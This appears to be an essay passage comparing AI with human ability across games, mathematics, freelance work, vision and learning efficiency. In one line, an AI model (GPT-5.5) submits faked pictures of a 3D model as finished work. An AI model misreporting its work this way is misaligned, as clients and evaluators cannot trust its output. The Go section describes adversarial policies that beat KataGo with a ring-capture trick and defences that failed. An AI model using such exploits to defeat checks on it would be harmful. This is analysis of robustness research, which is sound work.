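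Like MuZero, Dreamer learns a model of its environment. It then practises inside the model, in imagined sequences of 16 steps, while a separate network estimates the rewards that would come later. Several techniques let the same settings work everywhere. One of them compresses large numbers before the network has to predict them:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

Taking the natural logarithm of one plus the reward turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9, so the same settings can work for a game that awards a single point and one that awards thousands.

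In Minecraft, Dreamer learned to find diamonds without any human examples. A player has to obtain a series of 12 items in a randomly generated world, and experienced people take about 20 minutes to get a diamond. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every Dreamer agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. Breaking blocks normally requires holding down a key for a long time, but the researchers made this easier.

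Dreamer is better evidence of breadth than of superhuman skill, since Hafner and colleagues mostly compared it with other algorithms. It also learns each task from scratch, and in their preprint Hafner and colleagues leave building a single model for many kinds of task to future work.

### Games with hidden information

Chess and Go players can see the whole position, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good decision in poker also depends on what a player would have done with different cards. Suppose a pot contains two chips, and a player may bet two more. If the player bets only with winning cards, the opponent can always fold, and the bets earn nothing extra. If the player bluffs too often, the opponent can profit by always calling. The best mixture is one bluff for every two bets with winning cards, because calling and folding are then equally good for the opponent.

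The value of betting with a weak hand therefore depends on how often the same player would bet with a strong one. A search limited to the cards the player actually holds can't calculate that value.

Programs first overcame this in poker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Libratus beat champion players at two-player poker in 2017, partly with aggressive "overbets" that top players weren't using at the time. But the best poker methods need more computation as the number of possibilities a player has to consider grows. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ ways to arrange the pieces.

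Years of industrial research costing millions of dollars failed to master Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. Like AlphaZero, it learns through self-play, but it also trains a network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples likely arrangements of those pieces, tests candidate moves against them, and raises the probability of playing the moves that do best.

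Self-play can cycle through strategies without improving when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program may learn to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. Ataraxos uses a penalty to reduce this cycling. During training, it gradually relaxes the penalty and makes smaller changes to its policy.

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program wouldn't adapt to his play. Sokota and colleagues also used the same techniques to build record-setting programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi and a program that beat three leading players at a faster version of Stratego.

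In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used an even simpler method to train an agent for an online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent played against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. To make early wins possible, the researchers first placed the two bases close together and then moved them apart. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

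### How large is the margin?

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest official chess rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014. Recent computer rating lists put the strongest engines at about 3,600. If the two numbers were on the same scale, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.6 points in 100 games against one of these engines, or about three draws and 97 losses.

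But human and engine ratings come from separate groups of players. As Jones (2021) explains in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, we could add any constant to every rating in a group without changing the predictions for games within it. Only games between the groups can determine how far apart their ratings should be, and top players and top engines hardly ever play each other in rated games. If every engine's rating were 200 points lower, the predictions for games between engines would be the same, but Carlsen's expected score would rise from 1.6% to 4.8%.

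*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) adds that biases in the set of games used to calculate Elo ratings can distort them. Engines are clearly far better than people at chess, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Direct matches avoid the problem of separate groups. The table converts some results into the rating gap that would produce them.

| Program | Human opponents | Result | Implied gap |
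|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Pim Niemeijer | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | About 300 points |
| Generals.io agent | One of the two strongest players | 189 wins, 67 losses | About 180 points |
| Generals.io agent | The other | 32 wins, 18 losses | About 100 points |
| ELF OpenGo (Go) | Four of the top 30 professionals | 20 wins, 0 losses | Probably over 300 points |

The Go result gives only a lower limit on the rating gap, and the true gap could be much larger. A program that won 86% of its games, which corresponds to a gap of a little over 300 rating points, would have about a 5% chance of winning 20 in a row.

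These figures don't show which program is furthest above people, because the same difference in skill can produce different results in different games. Good Stratego players have to act unpredictably, so weaker players win more often than they would in chess. Draws also hide differences in skill. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest, which implies a gap of only 100 Elo points.

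### Computation and playing strength

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much computation during training added about 500 rating points, enough to win about 95% of games against the weaker version. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time.

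Jones notes that the same ratio appears in a much simpler contest, where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps more computation simply gives a Hex program more strategies to choose from, though Jones says the matching ratios may be a coincidence.

Programs can also use computation to search while they play. On the 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar relationship between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

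The programs' strength rose smoothly with computation until they reached perfect play. Nothing about this process would make it stop near the human level. But each further gain of 500 points takes ten times as much computation as the last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year through better chips, higher spending and better algorithms. A Hex program whose effective computing power grew at that rate would gain about 500 points a year until it could improve no further.

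As the board grows, the computation needed for perfect play increases much faster than the computation needed for good play. Each increase in board size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Training to near-perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took about three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, training on a 19 × 19 board would take the same card nearly 100,000 years.

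A program also needs a good method for using its computation. Since no computer can search chess or Go exhaustively, programs have to judge positions before the game is over. Programmers wrote useful rules for doing this in chess, but according to *Learning to Play*, nobody could do so for Go, so Go programs had to learn from game records or self-play.

AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, nearly 900 times fewer than Stockfish. It used far more computation on each position, so it didn't necessarily need less computation overall. But Stockfish's advantage in the number of positions it examined didn't make up for judging them less well.

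### Games that people can play perfectly

Some games leave little room for superhuman play. A game is solved when somebody has proved what happens if neither player makes a mistake. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved by computer that perfect play in Othello leads to a draw, although the game has about 10²⁸ possible positions. Checkers is also a draw. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) says the checkers proof took hundreds of computers more than a decade, while its own proof for a small version of chess is short enough for a person to check. In full chess, tables give perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, but nobody has solved the game from the starting position.

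In a game that is a draw with perfect play, a person who makes no losing mistake can't lose, however intelligent the opponent is. Suppose a good player gets through a quarter of their games without a losing mistake, whatever the opponent tries. That player will score at least 12.5% against any possible program, so no program can be rated more than about 340 points above them.

A program that plays a game perfectly won't necessarily win the most games against people. It might accept an easy draw when another move would also guarantee a draw but give a human more chances to go wrong. To win more often, it would also need information about which mistakes people tend to make.

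How far a program can surpass people depends partly on the game. A careful adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no program can do better, but programs already play chess and Go far better than people. In Hex, Jones found that the gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 Elo points with each increase in board size.

### How people beat superhuman Go programs

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo's only loss followed a move by Lee that the program hadn't predicted. Later programs were much stronger, but they had a weakness that people could exploit repeatedly.

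*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could find out how it would respond in any position. With 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the attacker learned to win 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough to play far better than any human.

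The attacker doesn't play Go well. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is over 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Human amateurs avoid this trap easily, and most can beat the attacker.

People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have used the trick to beat several other top programs.

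KataGo's developer began training it on examples of these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the updated version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in most language models. New attackers defeated all three defences.

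| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, with far more search | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% |

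For comparison, Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's later versions need only 64 simulations per move to play at a superhuman level. More search does help KataGo resist attacks. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. But a new attacker then did better against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo used the same amount of search.

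Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings. Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays against copies of itself may never encounter a strategy that none of the copies would play.

They also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but became less effective when KataGo searched more.

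These results violate an assumption of the Elo system. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. The attacker's 97% win rate would put it about 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would put it near the bottom of the scale, so no single set of ratings can fit both results.

The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes that no program is really superhuman, because strong humans can beat the best ones. That is true if "superhuman" means that nobody can beat the program, but whether a program is superhuman depends on which sense of "better" we use.

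KataGo doesn't strictly dominate even an amateur, because the amateur does better against the attacker, and the attacker counts as an environment if we treat the opponent as part of the environment. The proof that every policy is Pareto optimal relied on environments built to reward one policy, and the Go attacker is a real example of such an environment that people found by searching. KataGo doesn't have low regret relative to the amateur either. It never changes its policy in response to losses, so it falls further behind the amateur with every game against the attacker.

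KataGo may still be far ahead on average, depending on how often its opponents use the trick. Suppose it wins 99% of games against ordinary professionals but only 10% against people who use the trick, while a typical professional wins half of all games against either group. KataGo then has the higher average win rate unless more than 55% of opponents use the trick.

None of this is evidence against the existence of an unbeatable program. Go is a finite game if a rule limits repetition, so an enormous table could list perfect play, and no trick could defeat a program that followed it from the winning side. Self-play has not found a strategy close enough to perfect to resist such tricks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a wider range of attacks, or updating the program while someone is attacking it, might help.

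The attacks weaken the evidence from matches against human champions. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the thousands of enthusiasts who used KataGo for years exploited this weakness. Niemeijer's 20 games against Ataraxos were a fair test of whether a champion could find a weakness in three weeks, but a program trained to look for one might still find it.

### From games to general intelligence

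Game-playing programs show that, for individual games, algorithms far above the human level exist, run on real computers, and can be found by methods that need little or no knowledge of how humans play. Since one program can contain many specialized programs, building one that outperforms people at nearly every popular board game would mainly take effort.

The step from there to virtually all human tasks is much larger, most obviously because training produces a separate player for each game. A person who knows chess can play a new variant sensibly after a short explanation, while AlphaZero would need to train again, using the variant's rules and a great many new games. Language models can at least attempt an unfamiliar game from a description, but they are trained very differently.

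Surpassing people may also be unusually easy in chess. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Evolution did not select for skill at chess, but it improved vision and movement over hundreds of millions of years. A large margin in chess is therefore weak evidence about the room for improvement in skills that evolution refined.

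The methods also depend on practice that is fast and safe to repeat. The simulator for Generals.io can run nearly 43 million turns per second on a single processor when the moves are random. People play two turns per second, so the simulator covers about eight months of human play every second. A medical trial or a new company can't be repeated millions of times, and some of the failures would be disastrous. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

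A game also comes with its own reward. Anyone can check who won at Go, but a court judgment or a political speech has no agreed score. Designers would have to choose a substitute, and a program might then score well without doing what they wanted, which is also a risk in the search for better algorithms.

MuZero and Dreamer show that planning with learned models can work, which could reduce the need for simulators. But both collected their data through trial and error in the game itself. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) points out that this is often infeasible for physical robots, because it's difficult to keep a partly trained robot safe, reset the scene after each attempt and provide rewards in real time. Its agent, Dreamer 4, instead learns to play Minecraft from recordings. This avoids the danger of practising in the real world, but the agent has to rely on its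 model for any action the recordings don't cover.

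## Do today's AI systems outperform people across all kinds of work?

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 can do far more kinds of tasks than any game-playing program. They are large language models that also take in images, write and run programs, and work on a task for hours, so we can compare them with people on almost anything people do at a computer. In November and December 2026, such systems settled two famous mathematical problems, but in the same weeks the best of them completed fewer than half of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard.

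### Two famous problems

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly prime numbers can occur. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for this count is off by at most about 1.1 million. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running it through several independent checkers. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

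People had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years. Expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward) would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. As thezvi points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, people had named this problem in advance as a test. That makes it harder for sceptics to reply that it happened to be easy for AI, as they can when AI solves a less famous problem.

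Claude had human help with the proof. In a letter that thezvi quotes, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore probably fails the stricter test that Genewein and colleagues considered, under which human help should make virtually no difference.

The second result depended less on people. A linear operator moves the points of a space in a regular way, and a subspace is invariant if every point in it stays in it. When a globe spins, for example, the line through its poles is invariant. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The question is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. On December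 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that constructs an operator without one.

CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) describes the method behind Claude's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which joins operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces by very small changes and takes their limit. The idea came from an OpenAI draft on a weaker version of the problem. Claude read the draft on November 5 and had the proof by November 14. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal version of the proof, ran it through three checkers, and confirmed that it addresses the original problem rather than an easier one.

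AI systems did what no mathematician had managed on these two problems. OpenAI also released 706 significant AI-produced results on a single day in October. But an internal research model found the invariant subspace proof, while most published tests of other kinds of work cover publicly available models. The tests below may therefore not measure the strongest system in existence.

### Paid work

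The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much freelance work AI can do. Its 240 real projects come from the platform Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The AI receives the client's instructions and files. People then compare its work with a professional freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, says half of the projects took a professional at least 11.5 hours.

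In October 2025 the best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. By July 2026 the record was about 16%, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, but that pace has to slow within about four months because the score can't exceed 100%.

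Better models account for only part of the increase. In the July tests, a second AI agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the finished files, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while other models had $50. These differences matter for ranking models, but not for deciding whether some program outperforms people, because a model and its critic together are also a program.

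Fable 5.2 still failed to match the freelancer on 58.7% of the projects. According to Welingelichte Kringen, AI does best at audio, images, reports and organising data. It does worst when many files must be consistent, as in a three-dimensional model of a house that has to be right from every side. The index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and assignments that last for months.

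The human standard is very high in one respect, because each project has its own specialist. If the 23 fields were equally common, one person would need professional skill in nine or ten of them to match Fable 5.2's score. Hardly anyone has that range, so the model probably does better across the whole index than any individual, while losing to the right specialist more often than it wins.

The research organisation Epoch AI instead tested AI models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the successors to those two, met the standard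 Epoch expects of an employee.

AI may be further ahead in mathematics partly because mathematical work is easier to check. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything "you can definitely test". Lean can check every detail of a proof and reject a faulty one, but no similar tool exists for logos. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI to judge the freelance projects, it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a three-dimensional model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model. Ease of testing can't explain everything, though, because programming projects also often fail, even though much of a program's behaviour is easy to test.

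### Visual perception

AI systems also fail at tasks that need no specialist knowledge, such as counting the objects in a picture. Three recent tests suggest that much of the difficulty lies in visual perception:

- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgments about pictures, classified 8,573 failures by 24 models. Errors of visual perception caused 53% of them and abstract reasoning only 5%.
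- *TuringSpace* (2026) used interactive puzzles like those that websites use to tell people from programs. Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of 375 attempts and GPT-6 Astra failed 97. The models clicked and dragged accurately, but often misjudged depth, and sometimes misread the results of their own actions.
- *HumanSightBench* (2026) divided vision into 21 abilities. Eight models all failed 16% of the items in each of three runs, and 62% of the items that involved counting. GPT-6 Astra, which joined the test later, came first outright in 11 abilities but trailed a weaker model at perceiving colour.

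The models match or beat people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), which tests predictions of how a movement would change a scene, GPT-6 Astra answered 94% of questions about relative position correctly, compared with 87% for people. On harder questions, such as how many objects would be near a given one, it led by 86% to 71%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the margins are rough. Still, a system that judges distances better than people but counts worse can't be placed on a single scale from subhuman to superhuman.

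The management scholar Ethan Mollick calls this uneven profile "Jagged AGI". In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he writes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Given a single instruction, the model worked out how to control a tiny keyboard without public documentation and wrote six games for it. Mollick says its remaining gaps are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

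### Musk, LeCun and the meaning of the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof started a public argument about whether superintelligence had arrived. NDTV (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, said it had. On November 22 LeCun, who doubts that general intelligence exists, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He said AI still can't drive a car at "level 5", meaning anywhere and in any conditions a person could manage. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

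Musk's claim fails under the definitions that researchers generally use. Bostrom's definition and the stricter one by Genewein and colleagues both require superiority in virtually every field. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that a program can outperform large groups of experts on one problem, because generations of mathematicians had failed to solve it. But success in one field, however hard its problems, doesn't meet either definition.

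According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that the proof exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. On this view, models are held back elsewhere by missing context and practical know-how, and "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". He may be right about where progress will come from, but the definitions concern performance, and an architect who lacks practical know-how still produces a bad building. Missing context also doesn't explain why models miscount the objects in a picture.

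Driving is one of LeCun's better examples, because an ordinary car already has the physical abilities it needs, and the difficulty is in perceiving and deciding. One reader replied that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Both may be right, because a taxi that works only in certain cities could be safer than human drivers there and still fall short of level 5.

The comparison with an eight-year-old is less useful because it tests a robot's hands as well as its program. There has been progress here too. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5.2 has controlled robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. The announcement gives no human score, so we can't tell from it how far the robots are from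 matching an eight-year-old.

Musk's claim fails even if we consider only computer work, because the best model failed at more than half of the freelance projects, all of which were done on a computer. LeCun's examples refute the claim that AI is better than people at virtually everything, but they don't show that AI isn't intelligent, just as failing to learn to drive wouldn't show that a mathematician isn't intelligent.

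The answer changes with the sense of "better":

- **Strict dominance:** Current systems don't have it. No program can strictly dominate a person over all computable environments, and these systems also lose to people on ordinary tasks.
- **Average superiority:** They have it under some reasonable weightings. If we weight the 23 freelance fields equally and compare Fable 5.2 with one person, it probably wins. If we compare it with a specialist in each field, it loses.
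- **Low regret:** They don't have it relative to human specialists. If a client needs the same kind of building model every week and the system always fails, it falls further behind an architect with each project.
- **Superiority on human tasks:** They don't have it, since human specialists still do better on more than half of the freelance projects.

### How much experience do they need?

LeCun's remark about the 17-year-old also raises the separate issue of how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. A trained model is the product of a learning algorithm and an enormous amount of data, so it may outperform a person even if the algorithm would learn much less than a person from the same experience. In May 2026, LeCun argued that real intelligence means solving new problems without any prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills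 of the singularity"* (2026).

The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that come with no instructions. A player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions a system takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

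$$\text{score for a level}=\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

A system that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, so trial and error lowers the result. When the test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score.

Results depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. An adapter from the model's developer can also preserve its internal reasoning from one move to the next. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* (2026), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

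| Model | Standard setup | Highest published score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The higher scores seem the fairer comparison with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. The adapter also contains no hints about particular games, unlike some earlier software that helped a model on one game but not on the next. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In these games, then, an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules in fewer actions than a typical person needs.

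However, the score measures efficiency only by actions and ignores any calculation between moves. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about 19,000 dollars. Developers may also have trained later models on similar games once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzles on which Opus 5 improved much less. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Newer models may not share this weakness, but the result shows that familiarity with a kind of game can easily look like a general ability to learn.

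Training a model takes far more experience than educating a person. LeCun says that developers of self-driving cars have billions of hours of data, while a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours. Even one billion hours is 50 million times as much. One reader objected that the teenager has also had 17 years of other training, but that amounts to about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion is still 10,000 times as many. Someone who read 250 words a minute for all 100,000 hours would read 1.5 billion words, while developers train large language models on trillions.

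These ratios are crude because a child also learns from touch and sight, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, while a model starts with random parameters. They also don't show how little data a good algorithm would need, since developers generally use all the data they have. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained from scratch and scored 36% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of reasoning from a few examples. Small models can therefore learn to solve some unfamiliar puzzles, but this is far less than a teenager learns. On present evidence, people still learn much more than models do from the same amount of experience, over a wide range of skills.

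A system doesn't have to learn efficiently to outperform people, because the definitions of superintelligence don't limit how much training data it can use. Developers also need to train a model only once to run millions of copies, so even very inefficient training can be worthwhile. Inefficient learning matters most where experience is scarce, as with a disease that only a few dozen people have had.
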